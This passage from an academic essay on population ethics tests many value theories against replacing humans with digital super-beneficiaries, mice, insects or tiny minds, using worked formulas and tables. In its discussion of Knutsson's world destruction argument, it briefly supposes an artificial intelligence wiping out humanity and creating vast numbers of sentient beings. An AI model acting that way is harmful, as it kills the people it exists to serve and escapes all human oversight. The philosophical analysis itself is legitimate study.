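One such function is *g*(*n*) = 100(1 − 0.99^*n*). The first individual adds 1 to *g*, and each later one adds 1% less than the one before. Ten humans at welfare 1 score about 9.6, close to their total of 10. The 100 humans of the running example score only about 63, and the 1,000 super-beneficiaries score about 10,000.

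Every replacement in the sequence raises this score, since it increases both the average and the number of individuals. Tarsney and Thomas prove that whenever totalism and averageism both rank one population above another, every view of this form does too, whatever the exact shape of *g*. Hurka's principles therefore can't rank humans higher here by weighing quantity and quality differently, because the super-beneficiaries have more of both.

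Adding the human who uses no resources also has much the same effect as before. With 1,000 super-beneficiaries, she lowers the score by about 10. On this function, she makes the world better only if there is exactly one super-beneficiary, even though the view resembles totalism in small populations. With two, she already makes it very slightly worse, because she has so much less welfare than they do that even a slight flattening of *g* outweighs her contribution. A higher limit on *g* would raise this threshold. If *g* approached ten billion instead of 100, with the first individual still counting for 1, an extra human would improve the world until there were roughly 200 million super-beneficiaries.

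The last human's rarity does not count in her favour, despite what the analogy with endangered species might suggest, because *g* depends on the total number of individuals of all kinds. Her rarity would count only if humans and super-beneficiaries each had a separate curve, which would make the view a theory about groups.

Sider constructed a different compromise, called Geometrism, on which an extra happy life is always an improvement. It ranks people with positive welfare from best off to worst off. It counts the best-off person's welfare in full, divides the next person's by a constant *r* slightly above 1, the next by *r*², and so on. It ranks people with negative welfare separately, starting with the worst off. If *r* is 1.01, the 100 humans score about 64 and the 1,000 super-beneficiaries about 10,100. The free human now adds value, but only about 0.00005, because 1,000 better-off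 beings rank above her.

Geometrism also implies Beneficent Replacement without exception, even for the population with 99 beings at 1,000. If we list the happy people before and after a replacement in order of welfare, each position on the earlier list is filled on the later one by someone at least as well off, and the later list has nine more people. So a theory can hold that a happy human's existence never makes the world worse and still favour replacing all happy humans. Geometrism also has an ugly implication for distribution. In Greaves's example, one person has a welfare of 100 and another has 20, and Geometrism implies that it would be worse if both had 60. Sider does not defend the theory, but built it to show that compromise views need not share averageism's problem with mere addition.

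### Whose lives enter the average

Parfit pointed out in 1984 that an average over everyone who ever lives includes the ancient Egyptians. Whether a new life improves the world then depends partly on how well off the Egyptians were, so someone deciding whether to have a child would have a reason to study Egyptology. In Sider's version, the new person is a hermit who will have a good life and affect nobody. The hermit lowers the average if there were many Egyptians with excellent lives, but raises it if their lives were miserable. It is hard to believe that the value of creating the hermit could depend on this. Hurka's view has the same problem, because it also implies that adding a happy person can make the world worse.

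This is a strong objection to averageism, but it barely affects the verdict on replacement. For the past to reverse that verdict, the average over all lives, past ones included, would have to exceed 111 times the welfare of a human today. The case for continuing with ordinary humans is much more fragile. If past lives averaged 1.1, every new human at welfare 1 would lower the average, and averageism would imply that humanity should end even if no super-beneficiaries were available. (When the unaffected lives are numerous enough, Tarsney and Thomas prove, averageism ranks options as a critical-level view would, with those lives' average as the critical level.)

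An averageist could leave out the past and average only over lives that our choices can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that it is hard to see why improving one's own future should count in favour of an act that makes the world as a whole worse. They also show that two people who both accept this rule can end up working against each other. Suppose Ann must create either a life at 0 that ends before Ben chooses or a later life at minus 1. Ben must then create either three lives at 5 or one life at 6. If Ann chose the life at 0, Ben leaves it out of his average and creates the life at 6. If she chose the life at minus 1, it counts in his average, so he creates the three lives at 5 (an average of 3.5, against 2.5). Ann foresees this and creates the life at minus 1, because from her position that life followed by three at 5 averages 3.5, while the life at 0 followed by one at 6 averages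 3. Both of them would have preferred the life at 0 followed by three at 5 to this outcome.

Grill avoids Egyptology differently, by averaging the lifetime welfare of everyone born in a given year and then adding up the averages for all years. The Egyptians then affect only the averages for their own years. Suppose the 100 humans of the running example are born one a year for a century, for a score of 100. If ten super-beneficiaries were created each year instead, the score would be 10,000. But if all 1,000 were created in the same year, and years without births count as zero, the score would be 100, the same as for the humans. Grill's view therefore favours replacing a long human history with digital lives only if those lives are spread out over time, though anyone who can create super-beneficiaries can presumably also stagger them.

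*Average Utilitarianisms* (Hurka 1982) distinguishes six versions of average utilitarianism, some of which differ in how they treat time within a life. The version used here, which Tarsney and Thomas consider the most plausible, adds up the happiness in each life and then averages over lives. Another version averages over the people alive at each moment and then adds up those averages. In Hurka's example, almost everyone enjoys 1,000 units of happiness a year and one person enjoys 900. On the momentary version, that person's death would be an improvement because it would raise the average from then on. The same would be true of a human among super-beneficiaries at any point in her life. Averaging over whole lives doesn't have this implication, since dying early would reduce the welfare in her life without removing that life from the average.

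Hurka later answered the worry about killing by saying that principles for valuing populations need other principles alongside them, including constraints against taking lives (quoted in *Killing and Average Utility*, 2010). Such constraints may settle how we should treat her, but the momentary theory would still imply that things go better if she dies.

A third version averages happiness over the moments in each life, then averages the results over lives. This changes the conclusion for some super-beneficiaries. If a super-beneficiary has 100 times a human's welfare only because it lives 100 times as long at the same level of happiness, the two lives count equally and replacement is neutral. If its experiences are more intense, replacement is still an improvement. Hurka arrives at this version by asking why anyone should average over people but add over times, when the two problems have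 the same form. But it implies that if someone has enjoyed 1,000 units a year and will enjoy 900 from now on, it would be better for them to die today, because the remaining years would lower the average within their life. Few people would accept this implication in order to rank humans equally with long-lived machines.

### Counting copied and merged minds

Calculating an average also requires counting individuals, which is hard when minds run as software. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) imagines scanning the brain of a dying woman, Alice, and running the same conscious life many times on isolated computers. This would probably take fewer resources than running the lives of many different people, because it needs only one scan. Each run seems to have the value of a life, so *N* runs should have *N* times the value. Kent contrasts this with the intuition that once Alice's life has taken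 place, running it again adds nothing, which he calls "replication futility". A weaker intuition is that *N* runs of Alice are worth less than *N* different lives.

Replication futility can rest on either of two claims. The first is that repeated lives are distinct but add no value. The value of a population then depends on more than the welfare levels in it, so the theory is no longer welfarist in the ordinary sense. The second is that identical runs amount to a single life, as Kent thinks some views of consciousness suggest. A welfarist can accept this second claim because it only corrects the number of lives counted.

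The correction matters a great deal if all the super-beneficiaries in the running example are copies of one another. The table uses the same function *g* as before.

| Population | Average, copies counted separately | Average, copies counted once | Variable value, counted separately | Variable value, counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 humans | 1 | 1 | 63 | 63 |
| 99 humans, 10 copies | 10.1 | 2.0 | 671 | 126 |
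| 50 humans, 500 copies | 91 | 2.9 | 9,064 | 118 |
| 1 human, 990 copies | 99.9 | 50.5 | 9,990 | 100.5 |
| 1,000 copies | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |

On averageism, the way copies are counted changes the values in the middle rows but not their order, so replacement is still an improvement at every step. It can, however, affect comparisons with other populations. For example, the mixture of 50 humans and 500 copies is much better than a population of distinct beings at welfare 10 if the copies count separately, but much worse if they count only once.

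If copies are counted only once, the variable-value view no longer favors replacing every human. The first replacement improves the world because it adds a new and very happy life. Each later replacement removes a human and adds only a copy, which doesn't count, so the best population in the sequence has 99 humans. Totalism gives the same result under this counting rule, since the total rises from 100 to 199 with the first replacement and then falls back to 100.

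This protects humans only from being replaced by copies. Super-beneficiaries whose lives differ more than trivially count separately on anyone's view. Kent argues that if an exact copy adds nothing, a copy that differs only in the shade of one pixel of its visual field for a moment can add almost nothing. It is unclear how different two lives must be to count separately, and Kent doubts that we have a good way to measure the difference.

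A separate problem is that both views' scores depend on how welfare is divided among minds. Shiller gives the example of one model on one cluster of chips that provides conversation for a hundred virtual friends. Suppose the whole system has a welfare of 100. A world of such systems has an average of 100 if each system is one mind, but an average of 1, no better than the human world, if each is a hundred minds. If the 1,000 super-beneficiaries merged into a single mind with their combined welfare, the average would rise from 100 to 100,000 and the variable-value score from about 10,000 to 100,000, with no gain in total welfare.

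## Why the views agree, and whether equality or suffering changes the verdict

Totalism, prioritarianism, averageism and the variable-value views differ on when an extra happy life improves the world, but they all rank the super-beneficiary world above the human world. This is because they share a few assumptions that imply this ranking regardless of each theory's particular formula.

### A hundred for a hundred

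Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, calls one of these assumptions the Egalitarian Dominance Condition. Under this condition, population A is better than population B, "other things being equal", if A is "a perfectly equal population of the same size" and "every person in A has higher welfare than every person in B".

A population of 100 super-beneficiaries at welfare 100 is the same size as the 100-human population in the running example. The super-beneficiaries are all equally well off, and each is better off than any human, so Egalitarian Dominance implies that their world is better. This holds even if nine-tenths of the resources go unused, since ten super-beneficiaries live on what one human needs.

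Hong's argument needs a hundred steps and the transitivity of "better than" to link them. This one needs a single comparison, so rejecting transitivity does nothing to block it. (Rejecting transitivity also does less than one might hope for population ethics in general. Arrhenius, in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, shows how to prove its best-known impossibility results without it.)

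Egalitarian Dominance applies only when other things are equal. Thomas explains in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* that a population also determines facts unrelated to welfare, some of which may affect how good an outcome is. Someone who thinks the end of human music would be bad in itself can therefore accept Egalitarian Dominance but deny that other things are equal here. A welfarist can't make this objection, because welfarists hold that only welfare affects how good an outcome is.

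Egalitarian Dominance is about as hard to deny as anything in the subject. An impossibility theorem, in this context, proves that no axiology can satisfy all of a short list of plausible conditions. Arrhenius has developed six such theorems, and Thomas's table of their premises shows that Egalitarian Dominance is the only condition that appears in all six. In the 2011 theorem, its four companions are roughly these:

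- General Non-Extreme Priority: a slight gain for one person doesn't outweigh lifting enough other people from barely good lives to excellent ones.
- Non-Elitism: a slight gain for one well-off person doesn't outweigh lifting enough worse-off people to just below that person's level.
- Weak Non-Sadism: there is some number of bad lives such that adding them is never better than adding any number of good lives.
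- Weak Quality Addition: for any existing population, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives together with any number of barely good ones.

Since no axiology satisfies all five conditions, an opponent of replacement might propose to give up Egalitarian Dominance. The theories discussed so far tend to give up a different condition. Totalism violates Weak Quality Addition, as Arrhenius points out, because enough barely good lives can make up for any number of terrible ones. Averageism violates Weak Non-Sadism. Giving up Egalitarian Dominance in general would mean denying that a hundred people with excellent lives make a better world than a hundred others with mediocre lives, even when all of them are human. An opponent who wants to keep that judgement has to identify something other than welfare that makes super-beneficiaries different.

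The theorems are open to dispute. Hyde's *Rejection of the Impossibility Theorem for Theory X* challenges the earlier one that Arrhenius (2000) proved in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*. Thornley (2023), in *Papers in Population Ethics*, notes that all six depend on the assumption that a finite number of slight differences connects any two welfare levels. Lexical views reject this assumption. On the version he describes, a life contains higher goods (perhaps autonomy and meaning) and lower goods (perhaps sensual pleasure), and any difference in higher goods outweighs all differences in lower ones. But the case for replacement doesn't need the theorems. It uses Egalitarian Dominance directly, and lexical views satisfy that too. A lexical view could favour the humans if digital minds had only lower goods, because those minds would then have lower welfare than humans, however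 much pleasure they felt, and would not be super-beneficiaries.

However, Egalitarian Dominance only ranks complete populations of the same size. It does not imply that each replacement in Hong's sequence is an improvement, and it can't compare 1,000 super-beneficiaries with a mixture of 990 super-beneficiaries and one human.

### Ten for one

Three further assumptions fill this gap. Take any world in the sequence that still contains humans, and choose one of them, at welfare 1.

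1. Put a super-beneficiary in her place who, through bad luck, also has a welfare of only 1. The same welfare levels occur as before, so by anonymity the new world is exactly as good as the old one.
2. Raise that super-beneficiary's welfare from 1 to 100 and change nothing else. Someone is better off and nobody is worse off, so by the Pareto principle this is an improvement.
3. Add nine more super-beneficiaries at 100. Nobody in the sequence has more than 100, so the newcomers join at the highest level present. Suppose that adding happy lives at that level always gives a world at least as good as before. Then the improvement made in the second step survives.

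The resulting world, in which ten super-beneficiaries have replaced one human, is better than the original. The same reasoning applies to all hundred replacements, including the last. The argument starts with an unlucky super-beneficiary rather than a human whose welfare reaches 100, to avoid the objection that no human could have so much welfare.

The addition condition in the third step is much weaker than most principles about adding people. Thomas discusses a stronger one, Dominance Addition, on which a population becomes no worse if everyone in it becomes better off and any number of people with positive welfare join them. This principle would take us from 100 humans to 1,000 super-beneficiaries almost immediately, but it also helps generate the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose everyone in a population has an excellent life. By Dominance Addition, it is no worse to make those lives slightly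 better and add a huge number of barely good ones. If enough of the added people gain, a modest aversion to inequality implies that it is also no worse to then bring everyone to the same low level, just above that of the added people. Raising everyone slightly from there is an improvement by Egalitarian Dominance. The resulting population of barely good lives is therefore better than the original, which is the Repugnant Conclusion. This argument is Arrhenius's second theorem in Thomas's reconstruction.

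Someone who distrusts addition principles for this reason could still accept a weaker one that covers only lives added at the highest welfare level already present. That principle doesn't lead to the Repugnant Conclusion in this way. Averageism satisfies it, along with Egalitarian Dominance and the aversion to inequality, and ranks a small population of excellent lives above any number of barely good ones. But the weaker principle doesn't apply when newcomers at welfare 100 join 99 beings at 1,000, and averageism and totalism disagree about replacement in populations of this kind.

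These assumptions are sufficient for the conclusion but not necessary. A theory with a critical level of 105 violates the addition condition, and a theory that caps the value of welfare at the human maximum violates the Pareto principle, but both still favour the replacement.

A theory that rejects even one of the hundred replacements must reject one of the assumptions. It can reject anonymity, the Pareto principle or the addition condition, or it can deny that the worlds are fully comparable. Group-based views reject anonymity by giving weight to which kind of being has the welfare, and some person-affecting views reject it by giving weight to which individuals have it. Person-affecting views can also deny full comparability. Arrhenius allows for this, since he defines an axiology as an ordering that may leave some pairs of populations unranked.

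Incomparability weakens the third step in particular. Thomas notes that Arrhenius usually states Dominance Addition in a weaker form, where the original population is merely "not better" than the enlarged one. If we weaken our condition in the same way, adding the nine newcomers might produce a world incomparable with the one before. We could then infer only that replacement either improves the world or produces one incomparable with it.

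### Theories that penalise inequality

A mixed world of humans and super-beneficiaries is extremely unequal, so egalitarians seem well placed to object to replacement. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) describes the standard egalitarian view, which Parfit named telic egalitarianism. This view holds that it is in itself bad if some are worse off than others through no choice or fault of their own, as humans would be among super-beneficiaries.

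If only equality mattered, a world in which everyone was equally miserable would be as good as any. A simple way to count both equality and welfare is to score a world by its average welfare minus the standard deviation, a measure of how widely welfare levels spread around the average. The human world has an average of 1 and no spread, so it scores 1. After the first replacement, the average is about 10.1 and the standard deviation about 28.6, so the score falls to −18.5. The second replacement lowers it to −19.4. From the third onwards, every replacement raises the score, because super-beneficiaries are becoming the norm. After the tenth, the world scores higher than the human world, and after the hundredth it scores 100.

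This theory therefore rejects the first two steps of Hong's sequence and accepts the conclusion. It can reject those steps because it violates the Pareto principle. If one of the 100 humans went from 1 to 100, the score would fall from 1 to −7.9 even though nobody else's welfare changed. Subtracting only a fraction of the standard deviation would make the drop smaller, but once the fraction falls below about a third, the first replacement also becomes an improvement.

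Another egalitarian theory, maximin, scores a world by the welfare of its worst-off member. The human world scores 1, and so does every mixed world, because one remaining human keeps the score at 1. The first 99 replacements therefore make no difference, and the last raises the score from 1 to 100. Maximin violates the Pareto principle too, since a gain to anyone but the worst-off doesn't change the score. The usual repair, leximin, breaks ties by comparing the second worst-off in each world, then the third, and so on. Each replacement leaves one fewer individual at welfare 1, so every replacement is an improvement under leximin.

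The Gini coefficient gives a gentler penalty. As Mogensen defines it, it is the sum of the differences in welfare between all pairs of people, divided by the square of the population size and by average welfare. It is 0 under perfect equality and approaches 1 when a tiny minority has nearly all the welfare. Multiplying average welfare by one minus this coefficient gives a score. At least when nobody's welfare is negative, the score equals the average welfare of the worse-off of two individuals drawn at random, where the same individual can be drawn twice. After the first replacement the coefficient is about 0.82, but average welfare has risen tenfold, so the score rises from 1 to 1.8. Every later replacement raises it too.

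| Replacements made | Average minus standard deviation | Welfare of the worst-off | Gini-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −18.5 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 2 | −19.4 | 1 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 1 | 28.4 |
| 50 | 62.5 | 1 | 82.8 |
| 99 | 96.8 | 1 | 99.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The columns have the same first and last rows but differ greatly in between. All three theories score a perfectly equal population by the welfare level its members share, so all three satisfy Egalitarian Dominance. Any such theory will rank the super-beneficiary world above the human world, however heavily it penalises the unequal worlds between them.

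Giving weight to equality doesn't protect the last human either. The simplest measure of inequality adds up the differences in welfare between all pairs, without averaging them. This sum is zero in the human world, rises to 98,010 after the first replacement, peaks halfway through the sequence, and falls back to 98,010 when one human remains among 990 super-beneficiaries. Replacing her returns it to zero, so equality counts as strongly for the last replacement as it does against the first.

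Mogensen also discusses Arrhenius's proposal of positive egalitarianism, which holds that relations of equality are good, not merely the absence of something bad. The human world contains 4,950 pairs of equals and the super-beneficiary world contains 499,500, so on this measure a large, uniform population of super-beneficiaries is much better than the human one even before we count its welfare.

All these figures assume that the population consists only of the beings in the example. But Mogensen takes equality to apply across the whole of time, so past humans can change the verdict. Suppose 10,000 humans at welfare 1 have already lived, and we compare adding 100 more humans like them with adding 1,000 super-beneficiaries. If the humans continue, everyone in history is equal, and the average minus the standard deviation is 1. If super-beneficiaries replace them, the result is about −18.5.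 On this theory, the human future is better whenever past humans outnumber the future super-beneficiaries. Egalitarian Dominance doesn't rule this out, because once past humans are included, the history that ends in super-beneficiaries is no longer perfectly equal.

This is the best egalitarian result for humanity, but it comes from the same feature that made the theory violate the Pareto principle. If the 100 future humans could live at welfare 100 instead of 1, the score would fall to about −7.8. The theory would count against our descendants' flourishing for much the same reason that it counts against the super-beneficiaries. Of the other two theories, maximin is neutral between the two futures because the unchangeable past is at welfare 1, and the Gini-weighted average still favours the super-beneficiaries, by about 1.8 to 1.

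An egalitarian could also doubt that inequality between humans and machines matters. Mogensen finds it very hard to believe that inequalities involving non-human animals matter morally, although he reports Shelly Kagan's argument that egalitarians must accept that they do if they think all beings have equal moral standing. If inequality matters only between beings of the same kind, the super-beneficiaries' advantage over humans does not make the mixed worlds worse, and the egalitarian objection to the first replacements disappears.

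### Theories that focus on suffering

Other theories give suffering more weight than happiness. Prioritarianism does so to some extent. Mogensen points out that on this view a life at −10 makes the world worse by more than a life at 10 makes it better. Negative utilitarianism counts only suffering, or ill-being, and ranks outcomes with less total suffering as better.

Lives with the same net welfare can contain different amounts of suffering. Suppose that each human life in the running example has 5 units of happiness and 4 of suffering, for a net welfare of 1. The human world then contains 400 units of suffering. If super-beneficiaries never suffer, each replacement removes 4 units, and the last one brings the total to zero. Negative utilitarianism therefore favours every replacement. A super-beneficiary's 99 extra units of welfare don't affect this result. Replacing a human with ten beings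 who felt nothing, or leaving the human's place empty, would reduce suffering by the same amount.

The empty world thus ties with the super-beneficiary world for first place. Mogensen mentions a version that breaks such ties in favour of the outcome with more happiness, and on that version the super-beneficiary world is better.

On negative utilitarianism, the verdict on replacement changes if super-beneficiaries suffer even moderately. Suppose each has 104 units of happiness and 4 of suffering, for a welfare of 100. Ten of them suffer 40 units in total, compared with 4 for the human they replace, so replacement makes things worse. Replacement is an improvement only if each super-beneficiary suffers less than a tenth as much as the human did. In this example, a welfarist theory ranks the human world above the super-beneficiary world, though it ranks an empty world above both.

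Less extreme theories count both happiness and suffering but multiply suffering by some weight. With these figures, a human life makes the world worse once the weight exceeds 1.25, and a super-beneficiary's life does so once it exceeds 26. Replacement remains an improvement until the weight reaches 28.75. As with critical levels, blocking replacement requires a far larger weight than the one at which ordinary human lives become regrettable.

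### The world destruction argument

The most common objection to negative utilitarianism arises from how highly it ranks the empty world. In 1958 R. N. Smart imagined a weapon that could kill every human instantly and painlessly, and argued that a negative utilitarian would have to approve of using it, since everyone would suffer at least a little if they lived on. Mogensen notes that the argument isn't quite valid, because it ignores other animals. The theory supports the end of all beings that can fare well or badly, and the end of humanity only as part of that.

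In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) tries to avoid any such duty by replacing the hedonistic account of what is bad with one based on needs. This may help with the killing, which presumably frustrates its victims' needs. It is less clear that it helps when comparing whole worlds, since a world where nobody ever lived contains no frustrated needs, just as it contains no suffering.

Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, argues that traditional utilitarianism, on which we should maximise happiness minus suffering, faces objections at least as strong as Smart's. Most people who use Smart's objection prefer this theory. In Knutsson's case Suboptimal Earth, someone can kill everyone and replace them with new beings, such as brains in vats or sentient machines, whose total well-being would be greater, possibly only slightly. In Suboptimal Paradise, the people killed already live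 without suffering, and their replacements would have slightly more well-being. Traditional utilitarianism implies that the killing would be right in both cases. Knutsson concludes that someone choosing between negative and traditional utilitarianism can't count world destruction against only one of them. He expects the same to hold for prioritarianism.

Knutsson considers several replies a traditional utilitarian could make, including that their theory recommends killing everyone in fewer situations than negative utilitarianism does. He answers that it isn't clear how to count situations, and that in some of them only the traditional theory recommends killing everyone. For example, replacing humans with the super-beneficiaries, who have 104 units of happiness and 4 of suffering, would increase both happiness and suffering, so a traditional utilitarian favours it and a negative utilitarian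 does not. Knutsson adds that killing to prevent something terrible, such as putting an injured animal out of its misery, is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, whereas killing to make room for happier beings lacks that justification.

A traditional utilitarian can try to make replacement sound attractive. Knutsson quotes Torbjörn Tännsjö, who has written warmly of humans being replaced by wiser successors and pictured a night sky in which every point of light is "a blissful robot". Tännsjö may have had a peaceful, gradual change in mind. But Knutsson thinks a negative utilitarian can describe just as vividly the torture that future technology might make possible.

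Another reply is that killing everyone would never in practice have the best results. Knutsson thinks this reply helps traditional and negative utilitarianism about equally. Both give strong reasons to cooperate with people who hold other values. For a negative utilitarian, human extinction might leave more room for wild animals that suffer, and an artificial intelligence that wiped out humanity might go on to create vast numbers of sentient beings. For a traditional utilitarian, an attempt at replacement might fail and destroy an enormous amount of future happiness. Knutsson leaves open which theory is more likely to imply that the killing is right, but he holds that anyone who sees a difference needs to argue for it.

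Utilitarians also say that good people should develop dispositions that would stop them from killing, whatever their theory implies about a particular case. Knutsson replies that the killing would still be right by the theory's own standard, and that negative utilitarians can make the same argument about dispositions.

His parity claim seems correct, but it is mostly about killing, and some of the symmetry disappears when we compare only the value of worlds. Traditional utilitarianism ranks the human world below one full of happier beings, while negative utilitarianism ranks it below an empty world. Many people who could accept the first ranking will find the second absurd. Knutsson does not, because he believes that no experience is positively good for anyone and that what we call happiness is the absence of trouble. If he is right, the highest possible welfare is zero and super-beneficiaries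 as Hong describes them can't exist. Under negative utilitarianism, replacing humans with untroubled beings would still be an improvement, but only because humans suffer.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Against negative utilitarianism*, accepts that many objections to negative utilitarianism have counterparts against classical utilitarianism, so he looks for an objection that applies only to the negative theory. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* describes his main case. In one outcome, everyone enjoys a century of pure bliss followed by a pinprick. In the other, one person is tortured for a century while everyone else feels neither pleasure nor pain. If the population is large enough, the pinpricks add up to more suffering than the torture, so negative utilitarianism implies that the torture outcome is better.

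The Center for Reducing Suffering answers with a thought experiment against classical utilitarianism. One person suffers a century of torture, and everyone else has fifty years of torture, fifty years of equally intense pleasure and then one tiny extra pleasure. With enough people, the tiny pleasures outweigh the one person's torture, so classical utilitarianism implies that this is better than a century in which nobody feels anything. Classical utilitarians will find this hard to accept, which restores at least some of the parity that Gustafsson denied.

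Gustafsson's case applies to replacement. If super-beneficiaries lived in pure bliss apart from one pinprick each, negative utilitarianism would rank a large enough population of them below the human world, even if some of the humans endured torture. This verdict against replacement depends on adding up pinpricks in the same way that makes Gustafsson's case so damaging to the theory.

The Center for Reducing Suffering recommends a view on which extreme suffering is worse than any number of minor pains. Gustafsson also objects to this view. If a sharp line separates severe from lesser pain, the view implies that it is better for everyone to spend a century in pain just below the line than to enjoy a century of bliss if one person must suffer the briefest pain just above it. The Center replies that one can accept the line, or hold that extreme suffering takes priority without any sharp boundary.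 Either version denies that enough pinpricks can outweigh torture, which removes the protection for humans. A world of blissful super-beneficiaries with a pinprick each then ranks above any human world that contains torture.

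## Small beings that are efficient but barely happy

The theories agree about super-beneficiaries, who each have far more welfare than any human, but they disagree about efficient beings who are barely happy. Suppose 1,000 small efficient beings at welfare 0.01 replace one human at welfare 1. The three-step argument for replacement can be applied again. First, a small being with welfare 1 replaces the human, which makes the world neither better nor worse, by anonymity. Her welfare then falls to 0.01, which makes the world worse, by the Pareto principle. Finally, 999 more beings are added at 0.01, and the theories disagree about whether these additions make up for the loss.

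### The Repugnant Conclusion and the limit on resources

Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion compares excellent lives with lives barely worth living, but Tarsney and Thomas state it more generally. In their version, for any two positive welfare levels and any population in which everyone has the higher one, there is a better population in which everyone has the lower one.

Thornley derives the conclusion from two premises. The first is that a life adds value to a population exactly when it is good for the person who lives it. The second is that enough lives of any kind that adds value can make a population better than any other. The first premise is false on critical-level views, and the second is false on lexical views, which rank some goods above any amount of others.

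Replacement by small beings resembles the Repugnant Conclusion, but resources limit how many small beings can replace a human, whereas the Repugnant Conclusion puts no limit on the number of barely good lives. A theory can therefore imply either one without the other. Totalism implies the Repugnant Conclusion, but it would favour the human if one human's resources sustained only 50 small beings at 0.01, because their total would be 0.5 and the human's is 1. A theory with a critical level of 0.005 avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because lives at 0.001 make the world worse however many there are. Yet it favours replacing a human with 1,000 small beings at 0.01, because they add 5 and the human adds only 0.995.

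### The case for mice

How many small beings a human's resources could sustain is an empirical question, which O'Brien (2024) tries to answer for an existing animal in *Totalism, Animals, and the Repugnant Conclusion*. He defines a species' "Efficiency of Welfare Production" as the rate at which its members convert resources into welfare, the quantity *w*/*c* from the first section. Someone who wants to produce the largest total welfare from limited resources, regardless of which species has it, should find the species with the highest rate and raise as many of its members as possible. He uses mice as an example because nobody reasonably doubts that they can feel pleasure, but he doesn't claim that they are the most efficient species.

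A human eats about 1.8 kilograms of food a day and a mouse about 3 grams, so one human's food could feed 600 mice. Even if a human enjoys a meal 100 times as much as a mouse does, the food yields six times as much pleasure when mice eat it.

To compare welfare more broadly, O'Brien needs the mouse's welfare range, the distance between the best and worst states it can be in at a given moment. Rethink Priorities had estimated this range at slightly over half the human range for pigs and a third for chickens, but had no figure for mice, so he assumes a quarter. Bob Fischer, who works on these estimates, told him he would guess about a third, with low confidence. Since a mouse lives about two years and a human about eighty, O'Brien's assumption puts a mouse's lifetime welfare at about 1/160 of a human's.

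Together, these figures give a more extreme case than the running example. Over eighty years, one human's food would support 600 mice at a time for forty generations, or 24,000 mice in all. If each mouse had 1/160 of the human's lifetime welfare, their total welfare would be 150 times the human's.

The factor of 150 is a rough estimate. A welfare range measures only what an animal can feel, so the calculation assumes that mice spend their lives as high in their range as humans do in theirs. It also leaves out housing and care. O'Brien accepts that a few humans might have to stay to look after the mice, unless machines could do it. But totalism would still favour the mice unless the estimate were at least 150 times too high.

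He also doubts that human-like digital minds would let us avoid this conclusion. Animal brains are much simpler than human brains, so they are probably easier to reproduce in software, which would make digital animals more efficient than digital humans. The small beings in the running example might well be digital mice.

### Insects, microbes and artificial minds

Sebo (2023), in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, extends the same argument to insects. He assumes classical utilitarianism and measures welfare by pleasure and pain. On these assumptions, if we had to choose between a population of humans and a population of ants with more total pleasure, we should choose the ants, all else being equal.

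His second case concerns beings that probably feel nothing. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's puzzle "Pascal's mugging", a mugger promises larger and larger rewards, until even a tiny chance that he is honest seems to justify handing over the money. Sebo calls the version with microbes "Pascal's bugging". Nematodes, microscopic worms with about 300 neurons each, may account for a large share of all the neurons on Earth. Even if any one nematode is very unlikely to feel anything, there may be enough of them to dominate a calculation of expected welfare.

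In the running example, if we rank the options by expected total welfare, the small beings rank higher whenever the chance that they have any welfare exceeds 10%. On the square-root version of prioritarianism, the threshold is 1%. If the resources for one human sustained a million such beings instead of a thousand, the totalist threshold would fall to 0.01%.

Sebo expects the question to arise for AI systems too. If our descendants spread sentient life beyond Earth, solar-powered networks of artificial minds could hold a much larger population than terraformed planets. Each artificial mind might be less likely to be sentient than a biological one, and have less welfare if it is, but their greater number could more than make up for this.

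He thinks that utilitarians should accept these implications in theory. Every moral theory has implications that seem implausible, and he expects self-interest, prejudice in favour of our own species and insensitivity to large numbers to distort our reactions to this one. Prejudice about species can't be the whole explanation, though, since many people find the Repugnant Conclusion just as hard to accept when everyone in it is human. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong agree that certain ethical principles would imply humanity's "radical deprioritization", given recent animal science and computer engineering. They note that one might find this absurd enough to reject the principles.

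### The best size for a mind

Neither mice nor nematodes need be the most efficient beings possible. A simple formula captures Shulman and Bostrom's point that the best size of mind depends on whether welfare grows more slowly or faster than cost. Suppose that a mind's welfare equals its cost raised to the power *a*, with a human at 1 on both scales. A budget *R* then yields total welfare of

*R* × cost^(*a* − 1).

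If *a* is below 1, the total rises as minds shrink, until they become too simple to have any welfare. If *a* is above 1, the total rises as minds grow. In the running example, each small being uses 0.001 units of resources and has 0.01 units of welfare, so *a* is 2/3.

The turning point is different for other theories. On square-root prioritarianism, the exponent becomes *a*/2 − 1, so the smallest minds are best when *a* is below 2. At *a* = 1.5, for example, it favours tiny minds, while totalism favours giant ones. Averageism favours the largest mind the resources allow for any positive *a*, because it counts only average welfare.

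Critical-level views can make a medium size best. With *a* at 2/3, the ideal welfare level on this curve is three times the critical level. Human-sized minds would therefore be ideal if the critical level were a third of a human's welfare, but nothing in the theory requires that figure. If *a* is above 1, giving no value to welfare above the human level also makes human-sized minds ideal, but only because the cap is set at that level. Even if human size were ideal, human brains might not be. Shulman and Bostrom observe that much of our cortex processes high-resolution vision, and blind people appear to be just as aware as anyone else. A mind of the same size could presumably produce more welfare by using that tissue differently.

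### Verdicts on the running example

The table compares the three worlds of the running example, using the same versions of the theories as before.

| Theory | 100 humans | 1,000 super-beneficiaries | 100,000 small beings | Small beings better than humans? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism | 100 | 100,000 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Square-root prioritarianism | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Yes |
| Asymptotic Prioritarianism, *w*/(1 + *w*) | 50 | 990 | 990 | Yes |
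| Welfare capped at 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Critical level of 0.005 | 99.5 | 99,995 | 500 | Yes |
| Critical level of 0.5 | 50 | 99,500 | −49,000 | No |
| Averageism | 1 | 100 | 0.01 | No |
| Variable value, upper limit of 100 | 63 | 10,000 | 1 | No |
| Variable value, upper limit of ten billion | 100 | 100,000 | 1,000 | Yes |
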